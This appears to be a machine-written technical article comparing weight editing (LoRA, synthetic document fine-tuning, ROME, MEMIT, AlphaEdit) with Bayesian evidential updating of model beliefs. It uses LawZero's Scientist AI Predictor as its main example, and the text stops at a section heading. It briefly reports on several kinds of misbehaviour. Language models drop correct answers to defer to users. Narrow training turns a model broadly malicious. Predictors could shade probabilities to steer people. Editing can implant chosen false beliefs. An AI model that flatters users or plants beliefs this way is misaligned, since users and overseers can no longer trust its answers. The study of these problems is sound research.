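# Direct belief editing compared with evidential updating in neural world models

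## Two ways to correct a predictor that is wrong

A neural network that learns to predict the world also learns false beliefs, which its operators sometimes need to correct. Direct belief editing changes the network itself so that it gives the chosen answer. Evidential updating gives the network evidence from which the right answer should follow.

A network trained only on medical writing from before 1980 might give a probability of 0.10 to the statement "Bacterial infection is a main cause of stomach ulcers", because doctors then mostly blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. The statement is true, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, in the early 1980s. An engineer could alter the network's internal numbers until the probability is 0.99. Or the engineer could give the network the results of trials in which antibiotics cured ulcers, and check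 whether the probability rises.

Both methods can produce the same number but affect the network's other predictions differently. If the network has learned from the trials, it should also expect antibiotics to prevent relapses, ulcers to cluster in households that share the infection, and much of the old advice about stress to be irrelevant. If an engineer has overwritten its answer to one question, these related predictions may or may not change, and only experiments can show whether they do.

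### Weights, context and credence

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and large networks have billions of them. During training, a program runs the calculation on an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold whatever the network has learned about what the world is like and how it works. The network's predictions reflect this learned content, which is called its *world model*. A *predictor* is a system that outputs probabilities for statements or observations and has not been trained to pursue goals.

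The *context* is the text a user supplies with a question. It affects the calculation for that query but doesn't change the weights. If adding a trial report to the context changes the answer about ulcers, removing the report brings back the old answer. A change to the weights applies to every user and every question until somebody changes them again.

The usual way to change them is *fine-tuning*, which means resuming training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper version: it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add on top. Many of a network's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ with 8 columns and $A$ with 8 rows, and uses

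$$W' = W + BA.$$

The original matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The 8 is the *rank*, which limits how complicated the correction can be. But the product $BA$ acts on everything that passes through that part of the network, so a LoRA update about ulcers can also change answers about other subjects.

Engineers also have more targeted tools. Locate-and-edit methods find the weights thought to store a fact and change only those. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains the network further on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true.

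In a *direct edit*, somebody picks the belief first and changes the model's weights or internal activity to produce it, whatever the evidence. In an *evidential update*, the model changes its probability in response to new evidence, which can come from the context or from training. Retraining a network on a larger body of honest evidence changes its weights, but it is still an evidential update because the evidence determines the final probability.

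*Credence* is the probability that a model gives to a statement. The term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. If a system takes in statements and outputs probabilities, the credence is the output. For a language model, which predicts the next piece of text, researchers have to extract it. They might ask whether the statement is true and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word, ask many times and count the answers, or request a percentage. These methods can disagree, so a reported credence depends on how the model was asked.

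### How far evidence should move a credence

Bayes' rule gives the answer for an ideal reasoner, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a trial reports that ulcers rarely return after antibiotics, and that this result has a probability of 0.60 if infection is a main cause and 0.05 if it is not (the figures are invented). The ratio is 12, so the odds go from 1:9 to 12:9 and the credence rises from 0.10 to 0.57. A second report of the same trial would not raise the credence further, but a second trial of the same strength would raise it to 0.94, provided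 the two trials are independent given whether infection is a main cause.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With natural logarithms, 0.10 becomes −2.2 and each trial adds 2.5, so the log-odds are 0.3 after one trial and 2.8 after two. Differences in log-odds show how much evidence a correction needs, which differences in probability do not. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes as much evidence as moving from 0.50 to 0.91. An engineer who edits the ulcer statement from 0.10 to 0.99 is in effect vouching for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891, which is more than two such trials could justify and less than three.

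Whether language models update as the rule requires is an experimental matter. One research programme, though, makes the rule its training target.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build what it calls Scientist AI, whose central component is the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05.

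The formal account comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They start from a prior $P_0$, a broad initial distribution over causal models of the world that favours models with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records gives the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n).$$

The earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes the posterior's answer to a question as an average of the predictions of all possible theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. In the ulcer case, a theory with weight 0.10 gives the trial result a probability of 0.60 and its rival with weight 0.90 gives it 0.05, so the averaged forecast is 0.105. Nobody can compute this sum over every theory of the world, so the Predictor is a neural network, $Q$, that approximates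 it. The training objective reaches zero only when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every query. The Predictor can answer directly, or average over explanatory statements that a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes.

The data also differ from a language model's. A processing step called contextualization sorts every record into two forms. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven results are entered as facts. Nearly everything else is entered as a communication act, a record that a named source stated something at a certain place and time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, in which the society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset records that the society stated this in 2025. Whether the Earth does so remains a latent variable, which the data never show directly and the Predictor must infer. In training,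 whenever the data include a claim that X, the Predictor must assign a probability to "X is true" as one of the candidate explanations for the claim. For the old medical textbooks, one explanation is that stress causes ulcers, and another is that doctors copied each other.

Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what contextualization must achieve, but they haven't supplied a finished algorithm. They assume that factual statements will keep their intended meaning in fields where the data contain almost only people's claims, and they say this assumption needs testing. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk to AI safety researchers, an audience member asked which part might prove hard, and Bengio named drift in the meaning of those latent variables.

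The 2026 paper's main result concerns safety. Training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world, so nothing in the training signal favours a Predictor that shades its probabilities to steer people. Could training produce such a Predictor by accident? Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event and call a Predictor dangerous if its deployment raises the log-odds of that event beyond a set threshold, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They then prove

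$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of dangerous Predictors is $10^{-20000}$.

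The algebra is short, and the argument depends on the two quantities, neither of which anyone can compute in practice. The theorem does not assume independence, so the extreme exponent illustrates the argument but does not follow from it. Searching for dangerous Predictors could refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not establish it.

For someone correcting a false belief, the scope of the argument matters more than the exponent. The argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, such as a wrong credence about ulcers. The accuracy argument does not rule out such mistakes either. It concludes that confident errors, such as a Predictor above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, become rare as training continues, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior, but some can remain after finite training.

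A Predictor of this kind can be wrong for two reasons. The network may approximate the posterior badly, in which case more computation should help. Or the posterior itself may be wrong because the data were thin or misleading, as they would be if they covered only pre-1980 medicine. In that case, more computation brings the network closer to the wrong answer, and correcting it takes new evidence. A direct edit could repair either fault on the question at hand, but the safety bound covers only Predictors produced by the specified training process, not ones edited afterwards.

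### What a person's objection is worth

Suppose a user types, "You are wrong. Bacteria cause ulcers." The Predictor treats this as one more communication act, which is evidence for the claim only to the extent that people are more likely to write it when it is true. If 3 users in 100 would write it if infection is a main cause, and 2 in 100 would if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the Predictor's credence that infection is a main cause rises from 0.10 to 0.14. If people would write it equally often either way, the credence should not change.

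Ten independent remarks of that strength would raise the credence to about 0.87, but ten people repeating one website would raise it little more than the first person did. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people can assert that the Earth is flat without changing the model's credence, because a shared false belief explains their statements better, given everything else known about the planet. LawZero expects the same property to protect against flattery, since prefacing a claim with "I believe" should not pull the answer towards it.

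Testimony can still be useful, because records include their source and a specialist with a good track record can earn a high ratio. But the Predictor's owners cannot correct it just by telling it that it is wrong, even when they are right; they would have to supply the trials.

An engineer could make what is in effect a direct edit by entering "Bacterial infection is a main cause of stomach ulcers" in the form reserved for facts. Conditioning on a fact sets its probability to 1, and the ideal posterior would adjust every related belief to match. If the engineer enters a false claim this way, no later evidence can lower its probability while the record stays in the dataset. Bengio and colleagues reserve the factual form for measurements, computations and proofs, and they ask for quality checks because they expect occasional labelling errors.

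Genuine evidence can go into the context of a query, after contextualization, or into the dataset for a later training run. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so a trial report in the context of one query corrects only the answers to that query.

### Why the experiments use language models

No finished Predictor exists to run these tests on. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in a Canadian magazine, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Language models, by contrast, are plentiful, and anyone can download and alter the weights of many of them.

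Language models differ from the proposal in what they learn to predict. A language model begins by learning which words follow which, so its raw probabilities describe text. A common error can therefore be a much more probable continuation than an obscure truth. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues along these lines that likelihood, the quantity this training maximises, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. The ordinary training format also does not distinguish "X" from "someone wrote X". Developers then usually train the model further to give answers that people rate highly. When a language model drops a correct answer after a user objects, the cause may be a habit of agreeing, which the Predictor's training is supposed to avoid.

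The Predictor is closer to current models in its network and optimization method than in its training objective and data format. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it can use the same kinds of network and the same gradient-based training, and that small-scale demonstrations might begin by fine-tuning existing models. The full design rules out starting from a language model, though Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments which do so could provide evidence about the approach. Findings about how changing a network's weights affects what happens inside it therefore have a fair chance of applying to the Predictor. Findings about how a language model responds to a document or a contradiction in its context apply less well, because the new objective and data format are meant to change that response.

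## Deciding what the model should believe afterwards

A language model can give a false answer even when its world model is right. Sturgeon, Africa and Black point out in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then assert the opposite when told to play Aristotle. Editing that model's beliefs about astronomy would change beliefs that were already correct. So before choosing a method, the operator has to find out whether the model holds the false belief, and then decide which of its other credences should change when this one does.

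### Does the model hold the belief?

Before it becomes a chatbot, a language model learns to continue text by anyone, including people who are wrong. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that it learns to simulate characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They freely ascribe beliefs to the Assistant but are wary of ascribing any to the network. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, discuss a stronger view, that a model's beliefs exist only relative to the author it is currently imitating. They note against this view that training on human ratings rewards truthful and consistent answers, which could give a model beliefs of its own, though nobody knows how far that training has gone.

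Marks and colleagues discuss a model that, after fine-tuning to use archaic names for birds, also gave the number of US states as 38. In their explanation, the training raised the model's credence that its character lives in the nineteenth century. If so, the model may still encode the fact that there are 50 states. Editing the number would leave the cause in place, and the model could still answer other questions wrongly, such as what the fastest way to send a message is.

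The easiest test is to have the model judge its answer without the role or instruction that produced it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does this by showing the answer to the same model in a fresh context, with only the original question. The model rates how far it believes the answer, and a separate true/false question gives a probability. If a model writing as a 1965 physician answers that stress causes ulcers, but rates that answer as false in the fresh context, the operator should fix the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

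A prompt can also change what a model believes, which makes the test less clear-cut. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini various identities. When the prompt cast it in a far-fetched scenario, such as guarding a secret facility under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify as Gemini again. When the prompt told it that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was very hard to make it drop that identity, though "Pretend you are Qwen" had no such effect. Smith and colleagues interpret the Qwen case as a real change of belief, and suspect that the prompt's plausibility makes the difference. They define a system as having a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps predict what the system does. A model can have a belief in this sense in one context but not another,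 so the operator also has to specify the contexts in which the correction should hold.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the difference inside the network using *truth probes*, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the scores of false statements that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. In a model that had turned broadly malicious after narrow training on harmful answers, the scores of false statements about historical evils rose by 0.28. A more thorough form of character training produced a rise of 0.12, but when challenged, that model defended its false claims about as often as the malicious one, so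 the two would have looked alike from behaviour alone.

The Scientist AI data format is meant to separate a claim from the speaker who made it, whereas the operator of a language model has to run tests to tell the two apart.

### Reading the credence

The operator also needs a numerical measure of the belief being corrected, and researchers mainly use four. Token probability is the probability the network assigns to the words of an answer. Stated confidence is the figure the model gives when asked how confident it is. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when judging its own answer. A truth probe uses the model's internal activations, not its output, to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true.

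Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked all four in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered a factual question, and a scripted user then asked again, agreed or objected. Stated confidence fell over the conversation, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while token probability often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved except when the user pressed a wrong answer and the model dropped a correct one for it. In those cases P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model had adopted an answer that it rated as probably false, which looks more like deference to the user than a change in credence.

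The probe in that experiment had learned to separate right from wrong first answers. Its score later rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so Tran concludes that the probe tracked how firmly the model would keep an answer rather than truth. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support to this reading, but four other models did not show the pattern on fresh questions. It is safer to draw the broader conclusion that measures that move in different directions on one transcript cannot all estimate a single belief.

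Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models how sure they were in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. If the formats measured one stable quantity, they would rank the questions similarly, but the correlations between them were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies, then passed on more than a quarter of those questions. Asking each question ten times and counting how often the answers agreed separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did.

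Other comparisons don't settle which measure to use. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion weights that state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, while probes do better than chance on the same questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favour stated confidence, token probability or agreement between samples, and finds that the best measure can depend on how one runs the comparison, even when the answers are identical. Most of these models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

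A probe can also pick up the wrong property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that scored above 80% on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, which are both true and accepted by the scientific community, so a probe may learn to detect consensus instead of truth. Before 1980, such a probe would have classified the stress theory of ulcers as true, and it would fail in the same way on any error that experts share.

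Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that it helps to determine the output. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies a related idea to behaviour, counting a correct answer as part of a structured belief when the model also answers neighbouring questions correctly. The same check works on errors. A model that attributes ulcers to stress, recommends rest cures and gives antibiotics little chance of working needs more correction than one that gets the cause wrong under only one phrasing.

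Direct editing also has a problem of its own, because a model can express confidence in more than one way. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model can express 80% confidence in the title of Beyoncé's latest album by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by always writing the title followed by "I am 80% sure of it". An engineer who raises the token probability to 0.95 may leave the written hedge unchanged. It is prudent to record several measures, in several wordings, before and after the correction, and to treat a change in only one of them as a change in that measure alone.

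### Three possible targets

Suppose an almanac dates a bridge to 1920, and the only other possible date is 1950. Before reading the entry, a model assigned the two dates equal probability. Its credence that the almanac is careful is 0.9. A careful almanac gets 99% of its dates right, and a careless one gets 60% right. A bridge from 1920 is riveted with probability 0.9, and one from 1950 with probability 0.2. All the figures are invented.

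After reading the entry, the model should give 1920 a credence of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951. It should give "the bridge is riveted" a credence of 0.951 × 0.9 + 0.049 × 0.2 = 0.866. Then someone finds the builder's contract, and the true date turns out to be 1950. The operator could ask for any of three results.

*Overwriting* changes only the credence in the date. *Intervening* treats the date as if someone had set it to 1950 from outside, so whatever depends on the date changes but its causes stay the same. *Conditioning* treats 1950 as a discovery about the world as it already is, so credences about causes and effects can both change.

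| Credence that | Before | Overwriting | Intervening | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bridge dates from 1950 | 0.049 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the bridge is riveted | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the almanac is careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.184 |
| the almanac's next date is right | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.672 |

Conditioning lowers the credence that the almanac is careful, because the almanac has now made a known mistake. A careful almanac would misdate a 1950 bridge with probability 0.01, and a careless one with probability 0.4. The error is therefore 40 times as likely if the almanac is careless, so the odds that it is careful fall from 9:1 to 9:40, a credence of 0.184. The probability that its next date is right is then 0.184 × 0.99 + 0.816 × 0.6 = 0.672.

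Under intervention there is no mistake to explain, because the printed entry is an effect of the date. If the bridge had gone up in 1950, the almanac would probably have printed 1950. Intervention also leaves the causes of the date fixed. If a new road prompted the town to build the bridge, learning the true date should change the model's credence about when the road opened, but intervening on the date should not.

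Overwriting leaves the model incoherent. It assigns probability 1 to the bridge having been built in 1950 and 0.2 to a 1950 bridge having rivets, yet still assigns 0.866 to this bridge having them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the standard objection to such combinations, the Dutch book argument, which is that someone who bets at incoherent odds will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The model places no bets, but its users may, and the answer they get about the bridge would depend on which question they asked.

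The right target depends on why the old credence was wrong. Suppose an almanac lists a bridge as green, but the bridge is now red. If the council repainted it after the almanac was printed, the right update is an intervention, which changes the model's expectations about new photographs without lowering its trust in the almanac. If the almanac was wrong all along, the model should condition on the correct colour, and so trust the almanac less. Overwriting is enough only for facts that nothing else depends on, such as an arbitrary catalogue number.

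If the almanac really is wrong about the bridge, the correction should also lower the model's trust in the almanac, even when thousands of other answers depend on it. An operator who corrects only the bridge's date and keeps that trust at 0.951 leaves the model overconfident about all those other dates.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Often the new evidence doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that water has damaged the contract, and a look at it raises the credence in 1950 only to 0.9. Ordinary conditioning can't use this as it stands, because it requires a statement that has become certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the usual remedy. If experience moves the credence in $E$ to $q$, then for any other statement $H$,

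$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P_{\text{old}}(H\mid E)\,q+P_{\text{old}}(H\mid \neg E)\,(1-q).$$

If $E$ is "the bridge dates from 1950", the credence in rivets becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.27. The credence that the almanac is careful becomes 0.259, and trust in its next date becomes 0.701. When $q=1$, the formula reduces to conditioning.

Jeffrey's rule also specifies what a model should believe after a direct edit to remain coherent. An engineer who sets the credence in 1950 to 0.9 can use the model's earlier credences to calculate what it should now believe about rivets and the almanac, then test whether it does. The edit still needs evidence to justify it, here with a likelihood ratio of about 175.

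The rule assumes that the conditional probabilities, $P(H\mid E)$ and $P(H\mid\neg E)$, stay fixed while the credence in $E$ changes, which philosophers call rigidity. This assumption holds if the new evidence affects the credence in rivets only through the date. A photograph marked "1950" that shows rows of rivets violates it, because the picture is evidence about the rivets whatever the date. Applying the rule to the date alone would then lower the credence in rivets even though the photograph shows them.

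The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg gives an example of a subtler failure, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone glimpses a reddish jelly bean and becomes more confident that there is a red one. If they then learn that the lighting is tricky, they should lose some of that confidence, although learning this before the glimpse would not have changed their confidence. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the bean's colour, cannot produce both results, because if colour and lighting were unrelated before the glimpse, the rule keeps them unrelated after it.

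Suppose an engineer changes a model's date for a bridge to 1950 because of a surveyor's report, and it later emerges that the surveyor visited the wrong bridge. If the edit stored only the new credence, the model cannot use the news about the surveyor to revise it. If the model had instead conditioned on the record "the surveyor reported 1950", it could lower its credence in 1950 after learning of the mistake. Ordinary conditioning applies because the record is certain, even though its content is not. This is an argument for recording testimony with its source, as the Scientist AI proposal does.

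Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that even when rigidity holds, some sequences of uncertain observations make the rule unsafe to follow, although none of the observations is misleading.

### Belief revision without probabilities

An older theory of belief change, AGM, uses no numbers. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it, a belief state is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. When a new sentence contradicts the set, the reasoner has to give something up, and on the usual account gives up whatever has the least explanatory and informational value. Philosophers have not agreed on a single way to choose.

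AGM would remove "the bridge dates from 1920" and anything held only because of that date. It has more trouble with the almanac, because even a careful almanac makes occasional errors. "The almanac is careful" and "the almanac misdated this bridge" are therefore logically consistent, and a theory based on avoiding contradictions could keep both. AGM cannot represent the fall from 0.9 to 0.184. It is still useful for the strictly logical part of a correction, such as dropping "the bridge is older than the 1930 railway station" when the date changes.

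### When the target is undefined

The almanac example has an exact answer because it specifies every probability. Hase and colleagues argue that real edits rarely come with this much information. Their critique lists twelve open problems, several of which apply equally when an operator supplies evidence instead.

The right response to new information depends on the model's background beliefs, which those who test edits seldom check. Suppose a second model has confirmed ten other dates in the almanac. Before the contract turns up, its odds that the almanac is careful are about 1,346 to 1. The single error cuts them to 34 to 1, a credence of 0.97, compared with 0.184 for the first model. Both models have updated correctly, but a tester with only one answer key would fail one of them.

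Evidential updating fully faces this problem, which Bayesian philosophers call the problem of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the rules of probability and conditioning don't even determine whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make someone expect the next to be black, because some starting credences lead to that expectation and others to the opposite. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting credences, while objective Bayesians add further rules. The Scientist AI proposal settles the matter by fixing one prior in advance.

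Another is the problem of many possible worlds. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. In the standard editing set-up, researchers insert the sentence and then ask the model for Obama's nationality, but Hase and colleagues can find no agreed answer to score against. Even a plain negation has this effect, since an edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where the new home is.

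Conditioning does give an answer here, but the answer depends on credences that nobody has measured. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to Obama being Canadian and 1 in 1,000 to Trudeau being American, and treats the two as independent. "Both American" is then ten times as probable as "both Canadian". This result depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, and a model's estimates of such numbers may be little better than noise. Conditioning also allows the conclusion that the source is mistaken, which most people would draw and which a bare edit rules out by design.

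Edit requests often lack the context needed to decide what else the model should believe. Editing datasets typically contain requests such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. This leaves unclear whether somebody moved the tower or it was always in London and everyone was wrong about Seattle. Moving it would be an intervention, and old guidebooks that place it in Seattle would still be trustworthy. Those guidebooks would be suspect if the tower had always been in London. Evidence largely avoids this ambiguity when its origin is included, as with a dated contract, but the ambiguity returns when a user pastes the bare sentence into a model's context.

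Some objections concern the claims being edited. Hase and colleagues found "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" marked as true in a dataset that researchers have used for editing, although people disagree about what it means. If biologists discover a species and establish that it is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts might disagree about how much. Changing the method does not make such questions precise. The benchmark by Hase and colleagues avoids this problem by using an artificial world with known probabilities and treating each edit as evidence of a stated weight.

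They also doubt that a few steps of training on a new answer would cause anything like rational revision. Ordinary training teaches a network to predict a fixed body of text and never rewards it for revising old beliefs sensibly when the facts change. This objection applies to evidential updates made through further training as well as to direct edits. They do cite one hopeful sign, which is that language models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable.

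Direct editing and evidential updating differ most over what Hase and colleagues call complete corrigibility, the wish for a model that accepts any correction its owners choose. A stress test of an editing method would change a belief that many others depend on, for instance by making the model believe that the moon is made of cheese. But no one can say what else should then be true, such as what the Apollo astronauts brought back. Evidential updating avoids this problem only because it doesn't guarantee that the model will accept a correction. If an operator's evidence is too weak to outweigh everything else the model has learned, the model's credence in the new claim stays low. The operator then has to find better evidence, override the model, or consider that the model may be right.

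## Changing the weights that store a fact

An operator can override the model with a locate-and-edit method, which tries to change one fact and leave everything else alone. The operator supplies a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "stomach ulcers", "result mainly from" and "infection". The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

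### Finding the fact

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer makes two additions to every vector. *Attention* adds information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and a *feed-forward* block processes each vector separately and adds the result.

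Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores facts using *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and records every internal vector. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its recorded value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the model needed.

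The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later moves those facts to the position where the model produces its answer.

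### The ROME update

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a *key*, $k$, which here represents the subject. The second, $W$, turns the key into a *value*, $v = Wk$, which represents what the layer recalls about the subject. On this view, $W$ works as a lookup table that stores many pairs of keys and values at once. ROME adds a pair with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

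- $\hat W$ is the edited matrix.
- $k_*$ is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before its name.
- $v_*$ is the value that would produce the new answer.
- $C = KK^{T}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use. It shows which directions those keys mostly point in, and researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text.
- $\Lambda$ is a column vector proportional to the gap between the wanted output and the current one.
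- The superscript $T$ turns a column into a row.

To find $v_*$, a program keeps the weights fixed and searches for a vector that makes the new object highly probable when the vector replaces the layer's output at the end of the subject's name. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats ulcers as a disease. The formula then gives the change to $W$ that makes the output for the subject exactly $v_*$ while changing the outputs for existing keys as little as possible, measured by total squared error.

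Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every output equals its key, and suppose the layer already uses four keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Then $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The subject's key is (1, 1), and the new answer needs the output (1, 3). The gap is (0, 2), $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1.25, so $\Lambda$ is (0, 1.6) and

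$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The subject's key now gives (1, 3), as required. The four keys at (1, 0) give (1, 0.4), a small error, and the one at (0, 1) gives (0, 2.6), a larger one. Without $C$ in the formula, every existing output would move by 1. Including $C$ shifts error from the common key to the rarer one and cuts the total squared error from 5 to 3.2.

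### Many facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, its scores were already falling by the 32nd edit. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) therefore developed MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which inserts thousands of facts in one calculation:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}.$$

$\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the subjects to edit, and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between their target and current outputs. $C_0$ plays the role of $C$, scaled by a number that sets how strongly to protect existing associations. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). It minimises the combined error on old and new facts, whereas ROME forces the new outputs to be exact. Meng and colleagues think this difference is why ROME's edits generalise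 better to reworded prompts when there are only a few edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed part of this compromise in *AlphaEdit*. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, then look for directions that none of these keys use. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a change that acts along those directions. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

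so the edited layer gives the same outputs as before for every key in the sample. Another term protects facts from earlier edits.

In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit cannot make the edit, because the existing keys span both directions. If the sample leaves out the key at (0, 1), AlphaEdit can edit along the second direction without affecting the four keys at (1, 0). The table gives the second entry of each output, with MEMIT restricted to one layer and AlphaEdit's stabilising term left out.

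| | Subject's key (1, 1), target 3 | Keys at (1, 0) | Key at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ROME | 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 2.11 | 0.22 | 1.89 |
| AlphaEdit | 3 | 0 | 3 (not in sample) |

AlphaEdit protects the sampled keys completely but does the most damage to the key outside the sample. Real models have few completely unused directions, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the sampled keys have almost no component along it. In real models, AlphaEdit therefore protects the sampled keys almost completely.

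### Does the location matter?

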